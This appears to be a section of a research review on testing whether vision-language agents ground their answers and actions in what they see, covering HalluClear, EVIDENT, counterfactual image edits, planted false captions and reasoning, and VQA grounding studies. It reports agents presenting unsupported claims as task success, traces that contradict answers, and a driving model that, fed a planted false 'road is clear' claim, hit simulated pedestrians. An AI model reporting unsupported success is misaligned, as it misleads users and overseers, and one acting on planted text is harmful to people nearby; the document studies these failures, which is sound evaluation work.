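| Perception: element attribute | It misjudges how an element looks or works | It taps a prominent button when it should drag the tint slider |
| Perception: element relation | It misjudges where elements are or how they relate | It misses the slot where the 8 pm row meets the Sunday column |
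| Reasoning: instruction | It ignores the instruction for the step | Told to click the first slide, it tries to open the settings |
| Reasoning: context | It contradicts the history, the permitted actions or its own reasoning | It types something other than the text it was given |
| Reasoning: logic | Its reasoning doesn't hold together | It decides to go back in order to see meeting details, though going back wouldn't show them |
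| Reasoning: fact | It lacks outside knowledge and makes something up | It takes Parinacota, a hamlet in Chile, for Paris |

Half of these types are reasoning errors, so the overall hallucination rate does not measure visual grounding alone. The mix of errors also varies between agents. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, had a peak in element-relation errors, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B made fewer perception errors but often did not follow the instruction for the step. Annotators can give one response up to three labels because a single mistake can fit several types. For example, when the booking agent wrote that free cancellation was the lower button but clicked the upper one, it may have misplaced the click (element relation) or departed from its own reasoning (context).

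### How reliable are HalluClear's judges?

Jin and colleagues use vision-language models as judges, but first test them on agent responses that members of the research team labelled by hand. A judge classifies each response by the type of hallucination it contains, or as containing none that matters. The judge's credibility is the share of responses for which its label is among those the annotators accepted.

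The judges also see the action recorded in the original dataset, which might lead them to reject any other action. To discourage this, the test includes responses that differ from the recording but are equally valid, such as pressing the phone's back key instead of tapping an arrow on the screen.

The three chosen judges then assess all the agents on a shared pool of queries that tend to cause errors. For this stage, only the presence or absence of a hallucination counts. The table shows each judge's results on the qualification test and the hallucination rates it found, in percent:

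| Judge | Accuracy, hallucination or not | Credibility | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GUI-Owl-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.8 | 81.4 | 57.5 | 54.5 | 41.3 |
| Seed-1.8 | 78.7 | 68.8 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 76.0 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 40.2 |

All three judges rank the agents in the same order, but GUI-Owl-7B is 13 points worse than UI-TARS-1.5-7B with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and only half a point away from it with Seed-1.8. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the pool consists of queries that are likely to go wrong.

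The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the qualification test is unbalanced. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that about two thirds of the responses contain a hallucination, so a judge that always answered "hallucination" would be right about 67% of the time, only 9 percentage points below Qwen3-VL Plus.

Results on the test also depend on who labelled the cases. On one annotator's cases, the seven candidate judges were between 78% and 90% accurate. On another's, Gemini 3 Flash reached 91%, while the other six fell to between 57% and 63%. Jin and colleagues wanted judges to perform consistently across annotators, and only Gemini 3 Flash did. The second annotator may have had harder cases or applied different standards.

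The labels also changed during development. When several judges failed on a case, the annotators reviewed it and, if they all found the judges' answer reasonable, added it to the accepted labels. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but the judges' credibility scores come from the same revised set, so they are probably somewhat too high.

The judges' error rates in the qualification test don't seem to carry over to the agents' responses, so they can't reliably be used to correct the hallucination rates. Published figures imply that Qwen3-VL Plus wrongly flagged about 35% of the clean responses in the test. Yet it flagged only 23% to 26% of all responses from the three agents after Jin and colleagues had trained them further. At its earlier false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 35% even if every response had been clean. The rate was probably higher in the test because the clean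 responses there include the deliberately confusing ones. The hallucination rates are therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how often they hallucinate.

### EVIDENT: tracing the answer to the screens

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to report what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent answered that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition linked to stress and emotional exhaustion, and offers resources for managing it. But it had only reached a page of search results, with entries such as "Diabetes Burnout" and "Parental Burnout", and neither claim appeared on the screen. The answer sounds right and might be right, so a check of the outcome could pass it.

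EVIDENT tests for this with 220 tasks on live websites, 70 in English and 150 in Korean. The tasks are of three types:

- In semantic grounding tasks, the user's words differ from the site's. One user asks the US National Weather Service site about a "storm warning board", and the agent has to look for alerts and advisories.
- Contextual inference tasks leave some requirements unstated. A user with a tiny apartment wants something from IKEA for a cousin who sometimes stays over, so the agent needs a compact piece of furniture that doubles as a bed.
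- Visual grounding tasks depend on images, icons or layout. A user wants a pair of Nike Dunk sneakers on eBay with a visible authenticity badge.

For each task, people wrote a short list of facts that the agent must have seen to justify its answer. The IKEA agent, for example, must have seen that the item can serve as a bed without dominating the room. The list doesn't prescribe a particular product or route through the site. When two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, a third found the lists equivalent for 48 of them.

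A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then answers three yes-or-no questions about each run. Let s be 1 if the final answer completes the task, e be 1 if the required facts appeared on the screens, and g be 1 if those screens support the main claims in the answer. The three rates are averages over all tasks:

Task success rate = average of s

Evidence success rate = average of s × e

Grounded success rate = average of s × e × g.

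No rate can be higher than the one before it. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to complete 61 of the 70 English tasks. In 12 of these, it had not seen all the required evidence, and in another 10 it had seen the evidence but made claims beyond it. That leaves 39 grounded successes, or 55.7% of the 70 tasks.

The full results, in percent, are from May 2026 and predate several newer models:

| Agent | English: task | English: evidence | English: grounded | Korean: task | Korean: evidence | Korean: grounded |
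|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.1 | 70.0 | 55.7 | 81.3 | 70.7 | 45.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0 | 57.1 | 35.7 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 61.4 | 51.4 | 56.7 | 44.0 | 27.3 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 57.1 | 51.4 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Fara-7B | 57.1 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 54.3 | 35.7 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |

The agents rank differently by task success than by grounded success. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 comes second by task success but ties for fourth by grounded success, behind MolmoWeb-8B, a small open model. All the agents ran in browser software based on MolmoWeb, which may have helped that model, and the commercial models might do better in their developers' own software. Scores are lower in Korean, but the Korean and English tests use different websites and tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to language alone.

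Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 tend to fail in different ways. Across both languages, Claude gave a successful-looking answer without the required evidence in 29% of tasks, compared with 13% for Gemini. Gemini more often saw the evidence and then claimed too much (22%, compared with 15% for Claude). Claude seems to fail partly because it stops too soon. On the Korean tasks, its apparent successes averaged 12.8 steps and its grounded successes 17.4. But browsing for longer is not a general remedy, since Gemini's grounded successes on the same tasks were shorter than its apparent successes (15.9 steps compared with 18.9).

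In a separate assessment of the English runs, the three commercial agents interpreted the user's request correctly 91% of the time on average, but supported their choice with evidence from the site only 53% of the time.

The gap between task success and grounded success also depends on the type of task. Each cell below gives the task success rate followed by the grounded success rate, in percent:

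| Agent | Semantic, English | Contextual, English | Visual, English | Semantic, Korean | Contextual, Korean | Visual, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96 → 81 | 81 → 43 | 82 → 36 | 74 → 54 | 84 → 42 | 86 → 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78 → 44 | 81 → 24 | 82 → 36 | 78 → 50 | 66 → 12 | 78 → 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 → 41 | 67 → 52 | 82 → 64 | 62 → 46 | 44 → 16 | 64 → 20 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 59 → 44 | 57 → 43 | 55 → 50 | 20 → 4 | 16 → 6 | 12 → 4 |
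| Fara-7B | 48 → 37 | 57 → 29 | 68 → 41 | 6 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 56 → 26 | 52 → 14 | 55 → 27 | 16 → 6 | 28 → 10 | 28 → 14 |

The English columns cover only 21 to 27 tasks each, so a single task moves a score by 4 or 5 points. The Korean columns cover 50 each. On the Korean tasks, the three commercial agents' grounded success is lower than their task success by an average of 21 points on semantic tasks, 41 on contextual tasks and 47 on visual tasks. Semantic tasks are easier to ground because the evidence is usually text on the page, whereas contextual tasks require the agent to work out an unstated need and visual tasks require it to judge a picture.

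Nam and colleagues also told Gemini 3 Flash not to rely on its internal knowledge. Its grounded success rate fell from 55.7% to 48.6% in English and from 45.3% to 41.3% in Korean, and they conclude that prompting alone is not enough. But task success fell further, so the share of apparent successes that were grounded rose from 64% to 68% in English and from 56% to 70% in Korean.

### Can one trust EVIDENT's judge?

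To validate the judge, Nam and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 126 runs. The possible labels were failure, success without the required evidence, success with unsupported claims, and grounded success. The judge agreed with the human label on 91.27% of runs, with a kappa of 0.864. Two other models did about as well, with 88% and 92% agreement.

Much of this reliability comes from how the judge receives the evidence. It first writes down the text and notable visual details of every screenshot, then checks the agent's claims against those notes. Agreement with the human labels was 89% to 97% with this method, depending on the length of the run, and 58% to 72% when the same model received the screenshots directly. Showing the model a whole run at once required shrinking the images, which lost detail, while showing it eight images at a time lost the connection between distant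 steps.

However, the notes can leave things out. In one case, an agent recommended a table and correctly described the round top and slim legs in its photo, but the judge rejected this grounded answer because the notes omitted those details. In another case, the judge accepted an agent's statement that a photo of a recreation area showed a child playing in the sand, which the human annotators did not consider supported. The judge and the annotators agreed least often on visual tasks, at 86%, so some of the large gap on those tasks may come from the judge's errors.

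The judge is also very strict about reasons, with instructions to reject any claim that the evidence merely "suggests" or "implies". An agent that read a sofa bed's dimensions and concluded that the bed would suit a small apartment could fail unless the page stated this. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may give too little credit to reasonable inferences. An agent that scores lower on grounded success than on evidence success may therefore have invented something or drawn a sensible conclusion.

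The judge's verdict that an agent missed the required evidence is better supported. Three annotators reviewed 27 of Gemini 3 Flash's runs that the judge had put in this category, and all three agreed in 25 cases. They reviewed only flagged runs, though, so this doesn't show how many such runs the judge missed.

### What each test can and cannot find

HalluClear and EVIDENT can score the same run differently. If an agent misreads a menu, clicks the wrong item, notices the mistake and goes back, HalluClear's criteria would count the wrong click as a hallucination. EVIDENT would not penalize the click as long as the final answer was based on what the agent eventually saw. If an agent instead takes a reasonable action at every step but adds an unsupported claim to its final answer, only EVIDENT is designed to catch that claim.

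HalluClear tests agents on recorded tasks and takes the history at each step from the recording. An agent's own mistakes never affect its later steps, so the test can't show whether errors build up. In EVIDENT, an agent's mistakes do carry over into later steps, but runs stop after 50 steps, far short of the hundreds that agents take in *OSWorld 2.0*. HalluClear and EVIDENT share only one agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so their results can't show whether agents that hallucinate less at individual steps also give better-grounded answers.

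EVIDENT doesn't establish that the agent used the evidence it saw. In one task, an agent waited on the home page of Coursera, an online course provider, and then recommended a data analytics certificate as suitable for beginners. It failed because it never opened the page that would have confirmed this. If the home page had said "beginner level", the agent could have written the same answer from memory and still met the requirement to have seen the evidence.

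### What page structure could add

HalluClear and EVIDENT both rely on screenshots, but a computer usually has a more exact description of what is on the screen. A browser stores each page as a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM), and operating systems maintain a similar accessibility tree for screen readers. OSWorld can give agents the accessibility tree alongside the screenshot. A checker could use the same data to look up whether a Save button described as "greyed out" is disabled, or to compare a quoted price with the text on the page. This would make it less likely to repeat a vision-language model's misreadings.

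This would not work for every claim. Jin and colleagues point out that such structured text leaves out icons and the layout of the screen, so it would be of limited use for EVIDENT's visual tasks. A DOM may also contain text that isn't on the screen, such as text further down the page or in a closed menu, so a fair checker would have to consider only the elements visible at that step. The code may also not match the screen, for example if a button looks grey but still works. In that case, a test of visual grounding should go by how the button looked.

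The same issue could affect EVIDENT's results. Its agents received a screenshot and a text description of each page, but the judge used only the screenshots. If the text contained a fact that the screenshot didn't show, an agent could have reported it correctly and still lost credit for lack of evidence. Recording the text with every run would let a checker distinguish these cases from made-up answers.

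## How can one test whether the image actually drove the step?

An agent can describe a screen correctly and still act on something else, as in the hotel booking, where it clicked Continue out of habit. An intervention test can show whether the image mattered by changing the image or the words and observing what the agent does next.

### Three kinds of edit

Take the page from the same booking with two buttons, "non-refundable" above and "free cancellation" below. Suppose a better agent writes "Free cancellation is the lower button" and clicks the lower one. It may have read the labels, or it may have learned that hotel sites put the flexible rate second. A tester can return to that moment, make one change and let the agent continue:

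| Edit | What the agent then does | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant part of the image: swap the two labels | Writes "upper", clicks the upper button | The labels drove both the sentence and the click |
| | Writes "lower", clicks the lower button | A habit or an earlier memory drove both |
| | Writes "upper", clicks the lower button | The labels influenced the sentence but not the click |
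| | Writes "lower", clicks the upper button | The labels influenced the click without going through the sentence |
| Irrelevant part of the image: replace the hotel's photo | Clicks the same button as before | The agent passes the control |
| | Clicks the other button | The agent is unstable or reacts to any edit, so the label swap proves little |
| Reasoning only: change the sentence to "Free cancellation is the upper button" | Clicks the upper button | The sentence influences the click, even against the image |
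| | Clicks the lower button | The sentence has no influence, or the image outweighed it |

Most agents have some randomness in their output, so one run of each test isn't enough. Over many runs, a simple measure is

Image effect = P(click changes | relevant edit) − P(click changes | irrelevant edit).

If the click moves in 70 of 100 runs after the label swap and in 10 of 100 after the photo swap, the image effect is the difference, 60 percentage points. A metric from visual question answering research similarly compares removing relevant objects with removing irrelevant ones.

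### Wrong crops and wrong sentences

Liu and colleagues, whose zooming models hardly suffered when their crops showed the wrong region, tested the models' text as well. In their causal model, a response to an image and a question is a series of text steps T and crops V followed by an answer A, and both T and V can influence A. They define

Textual effect = E[A | do(T), V] − E[A | T, V]

Visual effect = E[A | do(V), T] − E[A | V, T].

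A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so each effect is a change in accuracy. To alter the text, GPT-4o inserted one mistake that favoured a wrong option. The wrong crops barely overlapped the originals. V* Bench asks about small details in large photographs, and HR-Bench uses images of 4K and 8K resolution. The effects, in percentage points, cover only the questions on which the model zoomed in:

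| Model | Test | Wrong text | Wrong crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* Bench | −13.09 | −1.05 |
| | HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* Bench | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| | HR-Bench 4K | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| New model by Liu and colleagues | V* Bench | −17.80 | −3.66 |
| | HR-Bench 4K | −17.80 | −0.63 |
| | HR-Bench 8K | −16.88 | −1.66 |

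All nine text effects are statistically significant, but only one of the crop effects is (the new model's on V* Bench).

The small crop effects don't show that the models ignore the image as a whole. The full image stayed in the input, so a model with a useless crop could still use the original. The researchers also held the text fixed while they changed the crops, so if the text already included what the model had seen in a crop, the model could answer from that.

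The two edits also differ in strength. A sentence saying that a green cart is black suggests a particular wrong answer, whereas a crop of the wrong region only removes information. Liu and colleagues repeated the crop test with random noise and with masks over the relevant object, which also only remove information, and again found small effects for the two existing models. A crop that shows a black cart would be a fairer match for the false sentence.

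Measuring effects by accuracy can hide changes too. If an edit turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 10% of answers changed. Liu and colleagues therefore also report how often answers flip in each direction between right and wrong, and text edits still caused more flips than crop edits in the existing models. Neither measure counts a switch from one wrong answer to another.

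The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer the V* Bench questions from the crops alone. GPT-4o could answer correctly from the crops in only 41% of Pixel-Reasoner's responses, while Pixel-Reasoner itself was correct in 87%. So on at least 46% of the questions, Pixel-Reasoner answered correctly with a crop that wasn't enough for GPT-4o. It must often have relied on something other than the crop, such as the full image or a good guess.

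Liu and colleagues blame the models' neglect of their crops on the training, which rewarded zooming in whether or not the crop showed anything useful. They trained a new model with the reward

r = accuracy reward + format reward + 0.5 × s × m.

Here s is 1 if a separate model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor m is the average crop size across several attempts at the same question, divided by the crop size in this attempt, so smaller crops earn a higher reward. Without m, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, usually twice.

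The new model's crops were sufficient for 76% of its V* Bench answers, and it seems to rely on them more than Pixel-Reasoner does. But the evidence is weak, since its drop of 3.66 points on V* Bench amounts to seven of 191 questions. The drops with noise and masks were slightly smaller and not significant. Wrong text also reduced its performance more than Pixel-Reasoner's on all three tests, so the new model depends more on its whole trace, including any errors.

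Liu and colleagues found no consistent relationship between crop quality and accuracy across their models and tasks. On HR-Bench 4K, for example, the new model's crops were sufficient more often than those of DeepEyes (51% against 44%), but its accuracy over all questions was lower (72.5% against 76.3%).

### Editing what the explanation cites

In Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing, the model's own explanation determines which part of the image to edit. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, describe four steps:

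1. The model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer.
2. Software breaks the explanation into visual concepts that it can test.
3. An image generator alters a cited concept by inpainting, which means redrawing that part of the picture.
4. The model answers and explains again. A language model helps to compare the two responses, which yields a Counterfactual Consistency Score.

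Suppose a model labels a photograph "winter, because there is snow on the roofs", and the generator replaces the snow with bare tiles. If the model now outputs "autumn, because the roofs are clear and the leaves are brown", its answer and explanation have changed with the evidence. If its explanation still includes snow on the roofs, the snow did not come from the new picture. The result is harder to interpret if the model outputs "winter, because people are wearing heavy coats". The coats may have been enough for the original answer, in which case the first explanation was incomplete but not false. Removing the coats as well would help to test this.

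Ding and colleagues tested several models on 120 examples from OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs that also require outside knowledge. They found substantial gaps between the concepts the models cited and those that affected their answers. A later paper on the method, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), uses 300 tests with verified edits. Verification matters because a bad edit can make a faithful model look unfaithful. For example, if an edit meant to remove snow leaves some in a corner, "winter" is still a sensible answer.

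Since the edits depend on each model's explanations, developers can't easily train a model to pass a fixed set of them. But this also means the test differs between models. It is probably easier for a model that cites a single decisive object than for one that lists five contributing details, so small differences in score don't mean much.

Another test is whether the explanation mentions the objects in the image that affected the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes an object, measures how much the answer probabilities shift, and checks whether the explanation had mentioned that object. If removing a traffic light lowers the probability of "stop" from 0.9 to 0.3, a good explanation should mention the light, but it doesn't need to if the probability falls only to 0.88.

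Across eight open models, explanations written after the answer named the decisive objects more consistently than reasoning written before it. This is a problem for agents, which usually write their reasoning before they act. It also shows the limits of the test. An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, so a model can do well on the test by naming the right evidence even when the text played no part in the decision.

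### Planting false text

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the images unchanged and added false text in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. The study, which also appeared at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR, covers five open models that other groups had developed from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. The models answered simple questions, such as how many chairs are in a picture or whether a lamp is above a table. In one condition, a false caption such as "This is an image with five chairs" came before the question. In another, the researchers began the model's reasoning with a false statement and had the model continue from it.

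Both kinds of false text reduced accuracy considerably. A control caption, "This is an image", made little difference, so the content of the false captions caused the drop. Correct captions raised accuracy. Adding a disclaimer such as "I could be wrong" raised accuracy after a false caption but lowered it after a correct one. The disclaimer should have made little difference to a model that checked captions against the picture.

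The models also differed in which kind of text misled them. When the task was to draw a box around a described object, and the false text named the wrong side of the picture, the overlap between the model's box and the correct one fell by these percentages:

| Model | False caption | False start to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% |
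| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% |

Video-R1 was more vulnerable than VLAA-Thinker to false text in the prompt, but less vulnerable to false text in its own reasoning. Testing with only one kind of false text would therefore give the wrong ranking of these two models for the other kind.

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether each trace reached the same conclusion as the answer that followed it. They call this faithfulness but say they mean only consistency. Three judge models all agreed on 89% to 94% of cases. When a trace began with planted false text, many correct answers contradicted the trace, and the models that best withstood the false text were also the least consistent. Contradictions also occurred without planted text. In one case, the trace described a single curtain in a room, but the model correctly answered that there were two.

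To see how this arises, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tested it at intervals. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in the required format and 0.1 for the format alone. Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses with a correct trace that matched the answer generally fell, even on unaltered questions. The share of correct answers with a faulty or contradictory trace must therefore have grown. Results varied a great deal between repeated training runs, sometimes more than between runs on different data, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its size.

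This result suggests that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the traces have become more reliable. Rewarding only the answer gives the model no incentive to keep the trace consistent with it. When Zhao and colleagues added consistency to the reward, the traces matched the answers better. They also mixed true and false planted text into the training data. Alone, this made the model more robust to false captions but did not stop the decline in consistency. When they combined the two methods, the model learned to earn easy rewards by following the true planted text, without learning to recognize the false text.

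Four commercial models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy and contradicted themselves less than the open models, but they were still affected. One, for example, called a cooler a "bucket" to make the picture fit a false caption. The comparison is imperfect for planted reasoning, because the researchers could insert the false statement directly into the open models' reasoning but could only instruct the commercial models to begin with it.

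### When scores and interventions disagree

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Uber, compared the two kinds of evidence directly in simulated driving. It first scored how often a model's stated intention (to accelerate, hold its speed or slow down) agreed with the speed it then commanded. ORION, an open driving model, scored between 74% and 100%, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. Alpamayo-1.5 scored as low as 13% when approaching a stopped car. By this measure, ORION's reasoning appears to explain its driving better than Alpamayo-1.5's does.

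The researchers then replaced the reasoning with text of their own on an empty city street. The table shows how much farther or less far the car planned to travel, in metres. The two columns use different time spans, so only the signs are comparable:

| Text in place of the model's reasoning | ORION, next 3 seconds | Alpamayo-1.5, next 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text, reinserted | 0.00 | 0.00 |
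| Accelerate | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Stop for a stationary car | not tested | −0.39 |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 | not tested |
| A text after which ORION had once braked | −0.43 | not tested |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 | not tested |
| The word "depicts", 150 times in each of three answers | −3.72 | not tested |

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. ORION planned to go farther when the text was an instruction to stop, and braked hardest for a meaningless string. The text that had once made ORION brake was a recommendation to keep its speed. The first row is a control, since reinserting a model's own words should change nothing, and it changed nothing.

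ORION probably scored high because the image influenced both its text and its driving. When a car ahead comes into view, the model writes about slowing down and also slows down, so the two agree even if neither affects the other. Alpamayo-1.5 lost points partly because it slowed early and kept writing that it should brake after the car was already crawling. This fits the mismatch that Manalu and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5 on real driving events.

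The models ranked differently on false claims than on the agreement score. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, ORION's text described things that weren't there in 50% to 72% of steps, compared with 17% to 19% for Alpamayo-1.5. Alpamayo-1.5 was also the model whose text influenced its driving, but with so few models, that may be a coincidence.

When editing the reasoning text doesn't change the action, the result is harder to interpret, because a strong visual signal can hide the text's contribution. Suppose a car brakes when the sum of two numbers, one from the image and one from the text, is positive. A stopped car that fills the lane adds 5, and the sentence "the road is clear" subtracts 2. The total is 3, so the car brakes, as it would have without the sentence. If the image instead shows a pedestrian at the kerb, which adds only 1, the same sentence brings the total to −1 and the car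 drives on. The text contributes −2 in both cases but changes the action only in the second.

Nguyen and colleagues observed this pattern in Alpamayo-1.5. They placed obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted a false claim that the road was clear, along with an instruction to accelerate. Without the inserted text, the car stopped every time. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but always stopped for a stationary car. A tester who used only the stationary car would have concluded that the reasoning was irrelevant.

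Alpamayo's developers trained it on real roads, so the simulator was unfamiliar to it. Nguyen and colleagues expect that this weakened its vision and made the text influence its driving more than it would on real roads. On one empty suburban street, Alpamayo wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck and failed to finish in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with the instruction to accelerate, it finished every time. This is direct evidence, from one model on one street, that false visual claims can contribute to failure in an unfamiliar setting.

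The result also shows a drawback of faithful traces, which is that a model whose reasoning controls its actions will act on false claims in that reasoning. If the reasoning doesn't affect the actions, the model avoids those errors, but its explanation is useless to observers. An earlier version, Alpamayo R1, responded much less to the stop instructions, shortening its planned distance by only 0.04 to 0.07 metres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the newer version's larger response to reinforcement learning that strengthened the link between text and action. But that version also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

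### Edits in the middle of a long task

An edit that changes one action also changes what the agent sees next. If swapping two labels sends the booking agent to a different page, its next step no longer has a counterpart in the original run. In the driving tests, the stationary-car text shortened Alpamayo-1.5's planned path by about 0.4 metres when the researchers edited single moments of an otherwise unchanged drive. When they kept inserting the text and let the car follow its new plans, the car had fallen 20 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. The direction of an effect can also change. ORION planned slightly longer paths when told to accelerate, but it drove slightly slower than usual when the text was present for a whole drive.

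Testing single steps from saved states avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether a mistake would affect the outcome of the task. Running every edited version to the end would show that, but it would take many more steps. For a task of 318 steps, the average in *OSWorld 2.0*, making all three edits at every step takes 954 extra steps if the agent stops after each one, and about 152,000 if every run continues to step 318. In practice, testers would have to choose a few important steps.

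The agent may also remember details from earlier screens. If it saw a price of £94 on one page and the tester changes the price to £120 on the next, an agent that keeps using £94 may be relying on memory, which is not the same as ignoring the screen. The fairest details to change are those that first appear at the step being tested. Otherwise, the tester must also change the earlier screens and the agent's notes.

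Finally, the edited images may be unfamiliar to the model. Noise, masks and clumsy inpainting produce pictures unlike those in the training data, so a model may change its answer because the picture looks strange, rather than because the edit changed something it relied on. An edit of the same kind and size to an irrelevant part of the image helps to separate these explanations. This is especially important when researchers use intervention tests to predict performance on unfamiliar data, because a model could do well on both simply by tolerating odd pictures. Testers of screen agents can often avoid the problem by editing the page's code, since the browser then draws the altered page as cleanly as the original.

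## What did research on visual question answering find about grounding and unfamiliar data?

Researchers tested the link between grounding and unfamiliar data on single images years before anyone tested it on agents. In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives one picture and one question, such as "What colour is the plate?", and gives a short answer. The models were far smaller than those behind today's agents. Most chose from a fixed list of answers and wrote no reasoning, so there were no visual claims to check. Researchers considered an answer grounded if it depended on the part of the picture the question was about.

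### Test sets with changed answer frequencies

A model can answer many visual questions correctly without seeing the picture. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that a model given only the questions answered 43% correctly on VQA v2, a standard dataset. The model relied on language priors, such as "tennis" often being the answer to "What sport" questions. This works on an ordinary test set because each answer is about as common there as in the training data.

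VQA-CP, short for "changing priors", does not reward models for guessing the most common training answer. Agrawal and colleagues grouped the questions by their first few words and their answer, so that "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group and those with "black" another. They put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, while making sure that nearly all the words in the test questions also appeared in training. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The kinds of pictures stayed the same, so a model that could recognize skiing should still have answered correctly.

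None of the tested models coped well. On the second version, the question-only model scored 16%. The winner of a 2016 VQA competition scored 36%, down from 60% on the original split, and a widely used model called SAN fell from 52% to 25%. (The researchers trained each model separately for each split, so these are not drops for a single trained model.)

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) made a similar split, GQA-101k, from GQA, a dataset that lists the objects each question depends on. GQA-101k has an in-distribution test and an OOD test, so researchers can evaluate the same trained model on both.

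### Training models to use the regions people marked

If models fail because they neglect the picture, showing them which regions matter should help. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used data from an experiment in which people saw blurred pictures and sharpened whatever they needed to answer a question. These records covered only about 6% of the dataset. Their method, HINT, penalizes a model during training when it ranks the regions of a picture differently from the people. The ranking depends on how sensitive the correct answer a is to each region i:

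S(a, i) = Σₖ ∂P(a | image, question) / ∂vᵢₖ.

Here vᵢₖ are the numbers that describe region i to the model. A high value means that increasing these numbers slightly would make the answer much more likely.

HINT raised the VQA-CP accuracy of UpDn, a standard model, from 39.5% to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues also trained the model's attention weights to match the human records. These weights set how much each region contributes to the picture summary the model works from. This training left accuracy at 39.4%, probably because the later layers could still work without using the summary. When the researchers masked regions one at a time, the effect on the answer correlated weakly with attention (0.10) and more strongly with sensitivity (0.48).

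Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that wrong answers can also depend on the right region. When asked what a man was eating, a model relied on the region with the banana but answered "hot dog", the more common answer in training. Their method, SCR, also penalizes the model when a wrong answer is sensitive to the key region. It reached 49.5% on VQA-CP with regions derived from people's written explanations, and 48.5% with regions matched to the nouns in the question and answer, which needed no human explanations.

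### The same gains from the wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, retrained both methods with deliberately bad guidance. In one version they inverted the importance scores, so the models learned to rely on the regions people had ignored. In two others the scores were random, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. Accuracy on VQA-CP, in percent, was almost the same each time:

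| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra training weakened the models' language priors, regardless of which image regions it pointed to. "No" was the more common answer to yes/no questions in training, and "yes" was more common in the test. With HINT, accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2%, while accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8% on number questions and from 47.2% to 47.5% on all others. If 80 of 100 test questions have the answer "yes", a model that always answers "no" gets 20 right, and one that picks between "yes" and "no" at random gets about 50. A model can therefore gain about 30 points just by no longer favoring "no".

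To test this explanation, the researchers removed the regions and added a penalty that pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. This penalty raised accuracy to 48.9% when applied to just 1% of the training examples. HINT also lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9% on the training data and from 64.4% to 61.3% on the ordinary VQA v2 test. A model that had learned to use the picture should not have lost so much accuracy on familiar questions.

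The methods hardly improved grounding, so the experiment doesn't show that grounding is useless. Even with the relevant regions, the region that most influenced the model's answer was among the three that mattered most to people in only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. These figures were higher than with the wrong regions, but accuracy was not. The effect of a large improvement in grounding remained unknown.

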